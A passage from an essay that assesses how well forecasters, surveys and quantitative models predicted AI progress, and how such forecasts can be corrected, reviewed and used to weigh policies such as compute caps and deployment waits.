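One figure in Todd's comparison needs correcting. He writes that most forecasters expected the time horizon at 80% success to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and that AI got there in April. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the spring 2026 LEAP medians as 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and three for the public. METR's result for Anthropic's Mythos model, published on 8 May, was three hours and six minutes, just short of the two higher medians.

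Those medians were still too low, and a simple calculation could have shown why. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best measured horizon was 1.5 hours. Growing from 1.5 to 3.5 hours by the end of December takes 1.2 doublings in a little over eight months, or one every seven months. That matches METR's original estimate, but METR had already revised the doubling time to just over four months for models since 2023. A four-month doubling time gives about 6.4 hours, close to Todd's prediction of six.

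The experts' longer-range forecast implied even slower progress. They expected an eight-hour horizon in 2030, while the superforecasters expected it in 2028. Even at the old rate of doubling every seven months, a horizon of 1.5 hours in April 2026 would reach eight hours in September 2027, so anyone who forecast 2030 needed a reason to expect a sharp slowdown.

However, forecasters sometimes overestimate AI. An earlier analysis on Open Philanthropy's website studied a prize tournament on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. Participants underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computation, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic measures.

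### Researchers and the mathematics that came early

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. Its main question is when machines will be able to do every task better than people.

| Survey | Respondents | Year by which researchers gave a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | About 2060 |
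| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 |

The forecast date moved by 13 years in a single year, after hardly changing in the previous six. The answers also depend heavily on the wording. In the 2023 survey, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, researchers put the full automation of every occupation at 2116, which is 69 years after their date for machines outperforming people at every task. It is hard to see why automation would take that much longer. Survey respondents can give both answers without reconciling them, but a modeller has to derive both dates from the same inputs and would at least need to explain the gap.

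For a while, the surveys still seemed accurate. About six years after the 2016 survey, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the survey's 32 specific milestones and concluded that the experts had got the pace "just right" overall.

Researchers' forecasts for mathematics were far too late. Todd reports that in December 2024 the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, around 2054. Twenty-one months later, on 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) recounts that the company reportedly used as many as 10,000 AI agents. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Williams (2026),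 in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, describes 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, which independent mathematicians verified the next day with several proof checkers.

The LEAP experts came closer than the 2024 survey but were still far off. In the panel's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), they gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. For 2040, a quarter of them gave at least 81% and another quarter gave 30% or less, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). Todd gave only a 7% chance by the end of 2027, because he expected a large gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new ideas.

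People who looked at recent results did better. In May 2026 an AI system disproved the unit distance conjecture, a long-standing problem in geometry. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), one mathematician predicted that progress would not level off soon and that AI would soon solve many problems nobody could dismiss as easier than expected. The Navier–Stokes solution followed within four months. But this forecast came after the surprising results had begun, and most of the survey answers came before.

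The biological anchors and takeoff models gave no date for a major proof, so they neither passed nor failed this test.

### Company leaders

Todd's rule of thumb is that events company leaders predicted within six months actually took six to 18. If so, the leaders were often late but seldom by much, which is a better record than the researchers'. But the rule is easy to satisfy because it was fitted afterwards and its range is wide. Leaders also make many loosely worded predictions, so their record depends on which ones someone collects. Todd credits Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, with foreseeing the progress in mathematics. Schmidt made that forecast in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy" at the time. The forecast was good, but one success picked out later from many public predictions is weak evidence that leaders forecast well.

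Insiders have an advantage because they see models before the public does. In April 2026 Kokotajlo and colleagues noted that some company researchers they respected kept predicting earlier dates for automated AI research than the group did, both privately and publicly. The group gave this some weight, but not much, because many other researchers expected later dates. By November the group's forecast had moved to 2027. Insiders also have an interest in sounding confident to investors, so their dates are more useful as an early bound than as a central estimate.

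### Extending the line

The table starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% time horizon of about one hour in February 2025. It applies three doubling times: METR's original seven months, 3.5 months from the 2024 models alone, and 4.5 months from the *AI 2027* timeline model.

| Date and model | 7 months | 4.5 months | 3.5 months | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.4 hours | 4 hours | 5.9 hours | 5.3 hours |
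| February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.1 hours | 5.8 hours | 9.6 hours | 12 hours |
| November 2026, best models | 8 hours | 25 hours | 64 hours | About a work week |

The last measurement comes from METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays the work-week figure and a current doubling time of 3.6 months. If the figure refers to METR's usual 50% success rate, the slow line is too low by a factor of 5, the 4.5-month line is too low by a factor of 1.6, and the fast line is too high by a factor of 1.6. Measurement error could account for either of the smaller gaps.

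The faster trend proved more accurate, but in early 2025 it rested on only six data points, as *METR time horizons now 10x/year* (2026) points out. Todd recalls that he often forecast halfway between the two trends because he couldn't tell whether the faster one would last. One reason to trust it was that the newest systems were reasoning models. Epoch AI later found that separate lines for reasoning and other models fitted most of its measures best, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. However, a plausible causal explanation can also mislead. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once the training method behind these models took up a sizeable share of spending on computation, but growth has not slowed so far.

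Someone extending a trend line in 2024 would have had less evidence, because METR had not yet published its series and most of the data points showing faster growth did not exist. Suppose they had somehow known the seven-month doubling time and started from GPT-4 in March 2023. METR first put GPT-4's horizon at 5.4 minutes, which implies 55 minutes for February 2025, almost exactly what METR then measured for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR has since lowered GPT-4's horizon to 3.5 minutes and raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's to 60, so the same line now gives 35 minutes and looks much too slow. For November 2026 it gives between five and seven hours, depending on the starting value. This forecaster would have been right that AI would soon handle tasks lasting hours, but would have predicted the actual task lengths about a year and a half to two years too late.

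Revenue forecasts also depended on which trend was extended. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year and was about $0.9 billion at the end of 2024. Extending that trend gives roughly $50 billion for September 2026, and the actual figure was around $65 billion. The *AI 2027* scenario had $38 billion for the largest company. The trend line was therefore closer than the scenario, but only for someone who chose the fastest-growing company. The respondents who applied two- to threefold growth to the whole industry did badly.

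### How much Todd's comparison can prove

Todd scores five of his formal LEAP forecasts. On three, the outcome fell within his stated range, and on the other two he predicted much slower progress than occurred. He also cites other people's predictions about revenue and mathematics. This is a small set of questions, and they are not independent. Better reasoning models raised scores in both mathematics and programming, lengthened time horizons and helped sell subscriptions, so one development could have made a forecaster wrong on nearly all of them.

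Progress sped up during his 18 months, so anyone inclined to expect fast progress would have done well, whatever their reasons. They would have done badly if the faster trend had faded. The hydrogen forecasts show that optimism about a technology doesn't by itself make someone a good forecaster.

The questions also come disproportionately from the areas where AI improves fastest. Developers can train a model intensively on problems with answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and code. METR's November update also included work that calls for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Few of the forecasts above concerned such abilities, and someone who expected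 slow progress in them has not been shown wrong.

### What a structured model adds

For a quantity with a measured history and a deadline a year or two away, the trend line is the benchmark for other forecasts. Neither superforecasters nor experts were more accurate than the trend line on AI, and a more elaborate model needs evidence that its extra parameters improve on it. The *AI 2027* timeline model forecast the time horizon about right, but mainly because one of its inputs was a doubling time close to the recent one. A planner should draw both the long-run and recent trend lines and plan for the range between them, because choosing between them matters more than refining either one.

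A trend line alone does not give a date for the automation of research, because the threshold it would have to reach is still a guess. Naam puts time horizons extrapolated from METR's tasks at 33 to 41 times those OpenAI and Google report for their own research work. Converting a measured trend into a date for an unmeasured milestone requires either a model or a guess, and a model at least shows which number the conversion depends on.

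For those distant dates, the models have so far given earlier forecasts than the surveys. In 2020 Cotra forecast a date of around 2050, which she revised to 2040 in 2022. Researchers surveyed in 2022 gave about 2060. In spring 2026 the median LEAP expert still put AGI at 2050, on the condition that it arrives this century, and the superforecasters put it at 2047. The definitions differ, and LEAP asks when most of its panellists will agree that AGI exists, which could be later than when AGI arrives. If powerful AI arrives within a few years, the modellers' forecasts will have been closer than the surveys'.

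That would not prove that modelling made them so. People who build such models tend to believe AI is close before they start, and Kokotajlo got 2030 from the same spreadsheet Cotra used to get 2050, with different inputs.

Group judgment is still the better choice for questions with no data series to extend and no mechanism to model, such as how governments and the public will react, which is where *AI 2027* did worst. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems probably now match superforecasters on its test of general forecasting questions. Before publishing, a modeller can therefore cheaply get an outside forecast of each input that was set by judgment, though these systems may also underestimate AI progress, as superforecasters tend to.

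## Using a model's output in a decision

Even after a planner has checked a model's inputs, curve, code and record, the forecast may still depend on a guess. The *AI 2027* forecasters and titotal disagreed, among other things, about whether anyone should act on such a forecast.

### Acting on a weak model

Titotal argued in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025) that a model needs strong theoretical support or a good fit with existing data before people use it to make decisions, and that AI 2027's timeline model had neither. Titotal saw some value in rough models as an exercise but objected to people basing life decisions on one, as some had done with *AI 2027*. Titotal advised looking for plans that work however AI develops and avoiding actions that would backfire badly if the forecast was wrong.

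The forecasters replied that nobody can avoid forecasting. Lifland gave the example of a student considering law school, which costs a lot at the start and pays off over a career. A student who ignores AI as too speculative is in effect assuming that AGI is far away, and one who avoids costly commitments because the future is uncertain is assuming that it may be near. Lifland would rather guess the chance of AGI before graduation, say 10%, and ask whether the degree is still worth it. The forecasters thought intuition combined with a model was better than intuition alone. They compared their work to war games about an invasion of Taiwan, which help armed forces prepare even though nobody expects the games to predict the war.

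*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes a similar argument about public risks. The engineers who warned about the space shuttle Challenger had no large statistical trials to draw on either. When officials can't avoid a choice, they have to compare doing nothing with the other options, using whatever rough probabilities they have.

The forecasters also favoured robust plans, but thought that a robust plan has to work whether AGI comes soon or late. Such plans don't always exist. For example, someone who wants to influence AI law and expects AGI in three years should probably look for a job with state legislators now, while someone who expects it in 30 years can spend the next ten gaining expertise. Lifland noted that "extreme uncertainty" could mean an equal chance of AGI in each of the next 1,000 years or some weight on the views of company leaders who expect it very soon, so citing it doesn't settle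 which plan to choose. Titotal declined to offer a rival forecast but was confident that a software-only intelligence explosion would not work, which is also a forecast and would change most estimates of what a slowdown achieves.

Titotal's point about overconfidence is stronger, since graphs and code can make a guess look like a measurement. A reader can guard against this by estimating how likely the model is to be wrong and adjusting the answer to account for it.

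### Allowing for the chance that the model is wrong

A calculated probability is correct only if the argument behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, allowed for the alternative with a standard rule of probability:

P(X) = P(X | sound) × P(sound) + P(X | flawed) × P(flawed)

Here X is the event, the vertical bar means "if", and P(X | sound) is the figure the model gives. Suppose a report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, but its argument has a one in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw. Suppose also that the chance of disaster is one in 1,000 if the argument is flawed. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million to the chance of disaster, which is 1,000 times the report's figure.

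A one in 1,000 chance of a flaw is optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract 0.1–1% of papers if all received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted.

The correction can matter even for moderate probabilities, because AI forecasts fail far more often than once in 1,000 times. Ord and colleagues thought it mattered little in that range, where it might turn 10% into 10.001%, but that holds only if flaws are rare. The model answers in this table are real except in the disaster example, and the other inputs are guesses that illustrate the effect.

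| Forecast | Model's answer | Chance of a serious flaw | Probability if flawed | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster in the example | One in a billion | 0.1% | 0.1% | One in a million |
| AGI by 2043, from the ten-step estimate | 0.4% | 20% | 20% | 4.3% |
| Superhuman coder by the end of 2027, from the original time horizon method in *AI 2027* | 55% | 40% | 15% | 39% |

The correction moves each answer towards what the reader would believe without the model, so it raises very low probabilities and lowers high ones. Its weak point is the probability of the outcome if the argument is flawed, which Ord and colleagues admit is usually the hardest number to estimate, so the forecast still relies on intuition. Readers can still use the formula to tell when more modelling is pointless. If there is a 20% chance of a flaw, and a 20% probability of the outcome given a flaw, refining the ten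 steps can't bring the combined answer below 4%.

Ord and colleagues estimate the chance of a flaw by considering the theory, the model and the calculation separately. For *AI 2027*, the theory is that an AI with a long enough time horizon can replace programmers, the model is the curve used to project that horizon forward, and the calculation is the code. If someone gives these an 80%, 60% and 80% chance of being good enough, the chance that all three are is 38% (0.8 × 0.6 × 0.8). What counts as good enough depends on the decision. The bug that moved the median by nine months matters for choosing when to start a two-year project, but hardly matters for deciding whether to prepare this decade.

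A second argument helps if it can fail independently of the first. If two independent arguments each have a 30% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 9%. If they share a doubtful assumption, that chance can be close to 30%.

Lifland made a correction of this kind by judgment. He forecast the superhuman coder for 2030, although the original model gave 2027 by its time horizon method and 2028 by its RE-Bench method, partly because the model might have a poor framework or omit important factors. Lifland and Jurkovic report that Jurkovic made a similar adjustment from 2027 to 2028, and FutureSearch from 2032 to 2033. In May 2025 Lifland's updated RE-Bench method also gave 2030, so his allowance for undiscovered errors had been about right. The allowance may still have made his forecast of the superhuman coder's arrival worse, since by November 2026 he thought an even more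 capable system, the superhuman AI researcher, would probably arrive in 2027.

Such corrections can make a forecast date earlier or later. In January 2026, Lifland's date for the automated coder was about a year and a half later than the new model's, but his date for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work was a year and a half earlier. He thought the model's takeoff was too slow because it left out the automation of hardware research and of the wider economy.

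### How much time a slowdown buys

The estimated delay from a policy is the difference between the dates a model gives with and without the policy. An error that shifts both dates equally cancels out, but an error about how much AI speeds up research does not.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling Anthropic's training delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland estimated that the delay would slow AI progress by two to three days, though he thought this slightly too low. The two views are compatible because a company can lose its lead in six weeks without AI progress slowing much.

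Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each model that "advances the frontier" to improve the capabilities of later ones, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Lifland modelled two milestones under this wait and under the 60 to 90 days Amodei proposed for the whole industry. Gould and Bostock modelled superintelligence under waits of 14 and 60 days.

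| Wait before using each new model for research | Superhuman AI researcher | Nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days (60–90 in Lifland's estimates) | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months | 126 days |

The training delay happens only once. Anthropic's researchers keep improving their algorithms with the models they already have, and the training run that starts in January will benefit from those improvements. They mainly lose six weeks' use of the next model. If research is 6% slower without it, they lose 42 × 0.06, or about 2.5 days of progress.

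A waiting period applies to every new model, so its effects build up. Suppose each new model takes six months of research at today's pace, and doubles the pace once researchers can use it. The models then arrive after the following numbers of months:

| Model | No wait | Half-month wait | Two-month wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Second | 9 | 9.25 | 10 |
| Third | 10.5 | 11 | 12.5 |
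| Fourth | 11.25 | 12 | 14 |
| Fifth | 11.6 | 12.6 | 15 |

With the two-month wait, researchers build the second model at the old pace for two months and at double pace for two more, so it arrives a month late. They therefore start using it to build the third model later, and so on. By the fifth model, the half-month wait has caused a delay of one month and the two-month wait a delay of 3.4 months. In Gould and Bostock's results, the delays are also longer than the waits, and the 14-day wait causes more delay per day of waiting (2.6 days) than the 60-day wait does (2.1 days).

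They attribute the modest totals to research continuing with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the newest. Most of the result depends on that assumption. If Anthropic's next model were a large jump that made research 50% faster, going without it for six weeks would delay research by 14 days rather than two or three. On one reading, Anthropic's benchmark scores show such a jump with the Mythos models. In the other direction, Lifland generously assumed that the wait would begin in January 2027 and cover every incremental improvement. A company that applied it only to major releases would gain less time.

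Amodei had earlier argued that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. A straight line through Gould and Bostock's two results suggests that gaining one year would require waiting about six months. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years and therefore require an international agreement.

Limiting computation has a larger estimated effect. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies use at most 15% of their computation for capabilities research. They roughly estimate that starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. In their example, a company uses 64% of its computation for this research, so the cap would cut that amount by a factor of 4.3. The growth rates cited earlier for OpenAI's spending on computation and for training runs were 3.7- to fivefold a year. At those rates, the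 company would need 11 to 13 months to restore the computation it uses for capabilities research to its previous level. This rough check ignores AI's help with research, but it doesn't rely on the AI Futures Project's model.

In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) rated compute caps as equally good as deployment lags or slightly better. They thought combining the two would be best if politics allowed it, because a cap slows research immediately and a lag has more effect in the long term.

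In other models, waiting periods have less effect. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computation^0.45. If the newest model makes researchers 10% more productive, removing it slows software progress by about 5%, while a 4.3-fold cut in research computation slows it by nearly half. He argues that AI caused less than half of Anthropic's recent acceleration, compared with METR's figure of 80%, and that this favours restricting computation.

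*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that algorithmic progress depends only on the computation available for experiments. In its model, halving the growth rate of computation therefore halves the growth rate of the time horizon, but a waiting period would achieve nothing, because the quality of AI researchers isn't an input. This assumption, which the paper acknowledges is contestable, rules out a software-only explosion from the start.

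The AI Futures Project's model had just given less than a 4% chance to the speed-up that its forecasters then inferred from METR's report. That miss matters here because these delays depend on how much AI speeds up research. Suppose each AI model in the example above quadruples the pace of research instead of doubling it. The two-month wait then delays the fourth model by 3.3 months instead of 2.75, so the policy gains more time. But even with the wait, the fourth model arrives after 11.25 months, which is when it would have arrived without the wait if each model only doubled the pace. Underestimating how much AI speeds up research can therefore make a policy look less effective than it is, and also make the remaining time look longer.

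A planner should treat these estimates as days for the training delay, months for the waits and about a year for the cap. The difference between 126 days and 100 or 180 is well within the model's error. The cap gains the most time in every model here, which is a better reason to prefer it than any individual figure.

### Weighing growth against extinction

Delay also means that people go without the benefits of AI for longer. The economist Charles Jones compared those benefits with the danger of extinction in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). In his simplest model, society chooses how many years to run a powerful AI. While it runs, consumption grows by 10% a year and there is a 1% chance of extinction each year. When society switches it off, both the growth and the danger stop.

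Running the AI for another year is worthwhile as long as

value of a year of life ÷ a year's consumption < growth rate ÷ yearly risk.

The right-hand side is 10% ÷ 1% = 10. Jones puts the left-hand side at about 6 for the United States today, so society should start. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters relatively more, so the left-hand side rises until it reaches 10. How long that takes depends on how fast the value of extra consumption falls:

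| Value of each doubling of consumption | Years to run the AI | Growth in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same as the last | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| Half the last | 4.5 | 1.6-fold | 4.4% |
| A quarter of the last | 2.4 | 1.3-fold | 2.4% |

Economists can't measure this input precisely, yet it determines whether society should accept a one in three chance of extinction or a one in 23 chance. With the same settings and infinite consumption as the reward, society should accept any risk short of certainty if every doubling of consumption is worth the same, but at most a one in seven risk if each doubling is worth half the last. Jones also found that people should accept more risk if AI would lengthen their lives, because extra years don't lose their value the way extra consumption does.

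But this input doesn't affect whether to run the AI at all this year. In all three rows, the answer is yes if the yearly risk is below 10% ÷ 6, or about 1.7%. Carlsmith's original 5%, spread evenly over the 49 years to 2070, is about 0.1% a year, which supports running it, while Soares's 77% is about 3% a year, which is above the limit. The limit also depends on growth. If AI raised consumption by only 5% a year, the limit would fall to 0.8%, and Carlsmith's 5% would exceed it if all the danger fell within five years, since that is about 1% a year.

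In Jones's model, society can only run the AI or stop it, but real companies can also spend more on safety. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its computation between capabilities research, safety research and customers. A regulator limits how much service customers can lose and how long any capability can be delayed. In the main version of the model, a good rule is to take extra computation for safety from customers, mostly early on. This lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is smaller. In both cases, the result is within one percentage point of the best rule Gan tested that also cuts capabilities research.

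Larsen and Dean recommend the opposite, giving customers more computation. They want to delay dangerous capabilities, while Gan's regulator limits such delays. Much of the disagreement is therefore about the goal, which a planner would miss by comparing only the two recommendations.

### Finding where the choice changes

Jones's 1.7% is a break-even value, the value of an input at which two options are equally good. A planner should calculate the break-even value for the input that decides the choice, then check whether it lies inside that input's plausible range, after widening the range to allow for errors in the model. If the break-even value lies outside the widened range, the model is accurate enough for that choice, even if its forecasts are poor.

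By this test, the delay estimates are good enough to show that a 60-day wait won't provide an extra year on its own, because the 126-day estimate would have to be too low by a factor of almost three. Gan's rule also passes for the starting risk of catastrophe, since it does nearly as well as the best alternative at both 25% and 75%. It might not pass for other inputs, such as the value customers place on the service.

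The two-to-three-day estimate is little help in judging whether Anthropic was right to delay its training run. Amodei's main reasons were to better secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. Six weeks may be enough for useful work on both, even if the delay barely changes when dangerous capabilities arrive. The decision depends on how much safer that work makes the next model, which the timeline model doesn't estimate.

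Jones's model fails the test for the yearly risk because informed people give estimates on both sides of the 1.7% threshold. Better figures for growth or the value of consumption won't settle whether to continue while they disagree about the risk.

Correcting a model can also reverse a personal decision. Suppose that in spring 2025 a programmer was considering a course that lasted until the end of 2027 and would be worthless if a superhuman coder arrived by then. If the loss in that case was twice the gain otherwise, enrolling was worthwhile only if the probability of that arrival was below one in three. The original time horizon method in *AI 2027* gave 55%, which favoured declining, and the corrected method gave 30%, which favoured enrolling. With a model that uncertain, the programmer would have done better to look for a shorter course, or one that allowed students to leave after a year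 without losing the rest of the fees.

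## Organising a review that finds errors

The correction that would have changed the programmer's decision came from outsiders who checked the *AI 2027* timeline model after publication. Dozens of people, perhaps hundreds, had already commented on drafts of the scenario. The forecasters say they also sent the timeline write-up to everyone who received the later drafts, but almost none of them looked at it. The few professional forecasters who studied it were mainly asked to supply values for its inputs, and nobody raised the problems that titotal later found. A long list of reviewers is therefore weak evidence that anyone checked the part a decision depends on.

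### How many errors reviewers find

*Error Estimation in Large Spreadsheets using Bayesian Statistics* (2009) describes an audit of 50 working spreadsheets that found errors in 1.79% of 270,722 formulas. Each mistake affected about ten cells on average, so there was one distinct mistake for every 560 formulas. At that rate, a model with 1,000 formulas has an 83% chance of containing at least one.

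People who build spreadsheets tend to underestimate their chance of having made a mistake. In an experiment that Panko (2000) describes in *Spreadsheet Errors*, the median builder put that chance at 10%, but 86% of the builders had made a mistake. Tennent and Partington (2024), in *Practical tips for the auditor's review of management's spreadsheets*, advise accountants to use an outside reviewer because people find only 34–69% of the errors in their own work.

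Outsiders working alone don't do much better. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016) reports that they found 60% of errors on average across nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants. Teams find more. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) cites a study in which students found 63% of errors alone and 83% in groups of three. If each student had missed errors independently, three would have found 95% (1 − 0.37³), so they tended to miss the same ones. Team members don't need to meet, since *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction* (2008) estimated that pooling three separate inspections would correct 81% of errors.

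The hardest errors to find are omissions, where the builder leaves out something the model needs. They made up 31% of the errors in one experiment and 53% in another. In *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010), people found 54 of 97 errors, while two auditing programs found almost none of any kind. Those programs are long out of date. *Just Ask the Model* concludes that the best AI reasoning models can now serve as extra raters of research papers, though rating a paper sensibly is easier than finding the faulty line of code.

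Many of these studies used students and small business problems, so the exact rates may not carry over to AI forecasts, but the pattern seems to. An outsider found the coding mistake in the *AI 2027* model, while Cotra's readers argued for years about her anchors and mostly overlooked her growth rate.

### Ranking the inputs and setting them blind

A modeller can run a sensitivity analysis on a crude version of the model to rank the inputs by influence, then research the most influential ones first. The analysis takes little effort, and it might have led Cotra to look harder at algorithmic progress. The ranking fails if the input ranges are too narrow or extend in only one direction.

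Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues (2012), in *What do I make of your Latinorum?*, propose a broader check called sensitivity auditing, which examines where a model's inputs came from and who chose the question, as well as how much each input changes the result. One example is a Dutch government estimate that overhead power lines cause 0.4–0.5 extra cases of childhood leukaemia a year, out of a national total of about 110. Reviewers listed 35 assumptions behind the figure. In a workshop that included experts from the institute responsible for the estimate, they ranked the assumptions by influence and then scored the evidence for each.

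The most influential assumptions had the weakest support, especially the assumption that power lines cause leukaemia at all. The most troublesome were hidden in numbers the institute had taken from other disciplines, so checking its own arithmetic would never have exposed them. Cotra's figure for algorithmic progress, borrowed from research on image classifiers, was a similar hidden assumption.

Saltelli and colleagues also insist on varying all the inputs together rather than one at a time. The modeller should do this before critics ask. In *Sensitivity auditing*, Lo Piano, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2023) give the example of the economist Nicholas Stern, who ran a sensitivity analysis of his estimate of the cost of climate change only after others had disputed it. They judge that analysis weak.

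Saltelli and colleagues warn that a complicated model can produce almost any result if someone adjusts its inputs carefully enough. One defence, which takes some discipline but almost no money, is to write down each input value and the reason for it before running the model. The forecaster then dates and explains any later change, and keeps the first result on record.

Kokotajlo came close to doing this in August 2026, when he chose inputs for three methods without first working out the dates they implied. There is little evidence on how much the practice helps in AI forecasting. It can't stop an experienced forecaster from guessing roughly what date a set of inputs will give, and it does nothing about a wrong equation.

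### Asking reviewers for numbers and publishing what they write

Open Philanthropy asked Carlsmith's reviewers for their own probabilities and published them in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, with each reviewer's main objections and some replies from Carlsmith. It invited some reviewers because it expected them to disagree with him, in one direction or the other, and it kept adding dated reviews until October 2023. The numbers made the disagreements easy to locate. Publication has a drawback, though, since one reviewer, an academic economist, declined to have the review published in that form. Nearly all the reviewers also gave a probability of advanced AI by 2070 that now looks too low, and the numbers did not reveal this shared error.

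Davidson's reviewers filled in a form that asked which sections they had read, how their views differed from his and how he should change the sensitivity analysis. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, one reviewer graded each objection by severity, so Davidson knew what to fix first.

| Objection | Severity | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Much of the evidence for the gap between partial and full automation is irrelevant | High | Largely supported: Crox's new guess about AI's position in that gap moved the date by eight years |
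| The default settings don't let AI make up for less training by thinking longer | High | Supported: reasoning models sped up progress |
| Better algorithms save more computation in larger training runs | High | Supported in direction: algorithmic progress looks faster on harder tasks |
| The model leaves out delays in putting AI to use | Medium | Unsettled |
| Nobody has tested the model on past years | Medium | Supported by a different model: a backcast exposed the *AI 2027* bug |
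| Brain comparisons within one species assume too much about training data | Low | Little bearing on the date so far |

Of the reviewer's objections, the one about algorithms came closest to the input that had misled Cotra. Davidson's model multiplies hardware by software quality, so a better algorithm saves the same proportion of computation at any scale. The reviewer pointed to a comparison of transformers with the older language model design they replaced, in which the transformer's advantage grew with the 0.18 power of the computation used. Going from 10^24 FLOP to 10^36 would therefore increase that advantage by a factor of (10^12)^0.18, or about 150. Davidson expected human investment alone to yield half an order of magnitude a year, so a 150-fold saving is equivalent to more than four years of progress.

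This reviewer also said he or she would not be surprised if a new trick, such as having a model reason step by step, took AI "over the finish line" within a few years. The suggestion was good, but it had no probability or date, so nobody can score it. Davidson's other reviewer, Kannegieter, made a clearer prediction about abstract reasoning, which proved wrong. His strongest objection was about how much researchers hinder each other's work.

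Epoch AI published two reviews of GATE, its 2025 model of how AI investment and automation affect the economy. In *Comments from Ryan*, Ryan Greenblatt reported spending about three hours on it and objected that GATE in effect ignores superhuman AI, including how better AI could speed up research and the building of chip factories. He added that it doesn't separate computation used for experiments from other computation, and that he often couldn't tell which of its many details affected the result. AI's effect on research was later the main reason for the AI Futures Project's November 2026 revision, so he had identified a mechanism that matters.

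The economist Ben Golub recommended publication. His main concern was that GATE uses one fixed number for how far people and AI depend on each other's work, although an AI system that assists experienced staff today may supervise or replace them later. He also wanted the model to include new kinds of jobs, and taxes or subsidies on investment. Nobody has yet shown whether these omissions change GATE's results much. Each reviewer mostly saw the gaps in his own field, which is a good reason to recruit reviewers from different fields.

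Epoch itself disclosed the strangest result in *GATE* (2025), which neither man's list of weaknesses includes. With the default settings, the model immediately puts 20% of world output into AI, which by Epoch's figures was roughly 100 times the actual share invested in AI computing. A reviewer can find this kind of problem in minutes by running a model on its default settings and comparing the first year with the real one.

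### What a criticism prize rewards

Jennifer Lin's April 2022 review of biological anchors won a prize in a contest for criticism of ideas in the effective altruism movement. Lin argued that the AI designs of 2022 might never scale up to AGI. She also doubted that anyone could define a set of possible designs that was small enough to search and contained a suitable one. If she was right, repeating evolution on a computer might fail, and the evolution anchor would not be a safe upper limit.

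Lin raised a serious objection to the reasoning, but AI kept improving with scale, and algorithmic progress was the input that mattered most. Her argument also pointed towards later dates, while most forecasts have since moved earlier. One commenter guessed that Lin thought her scenario was about 50% likely and Cotra thought it was about 10% likely, and considered even 5% generous. If the review had included such probabilities, readers could have calculated how far the objection moved the forecast.

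*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* collects similar criticisms. It lists Lin's criticism as raising the estimate by an unknown amount. One critic added the compute needed to simulate the animals' surroundings, roughly 10^28 to 10^30 FLOP, to a total of 10^41, which leaves the total almost unchanged. Another raised the total to 10^60 by including a simulation of every molecule on Earth. Even that increase could not have changed the median much, because the evolution anchor had only a 10% weight.

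A prize attracts people the modeller would not have thought to invite, and the organiser has to provide only the award and the judges' time. But judges have to choose before events show which criticism was right, so they are likely to reward depth and clarity. They could ask each entrant to re-run the model and report the new answer, which would favour criticisms that change a decision.

### Replicating a published input

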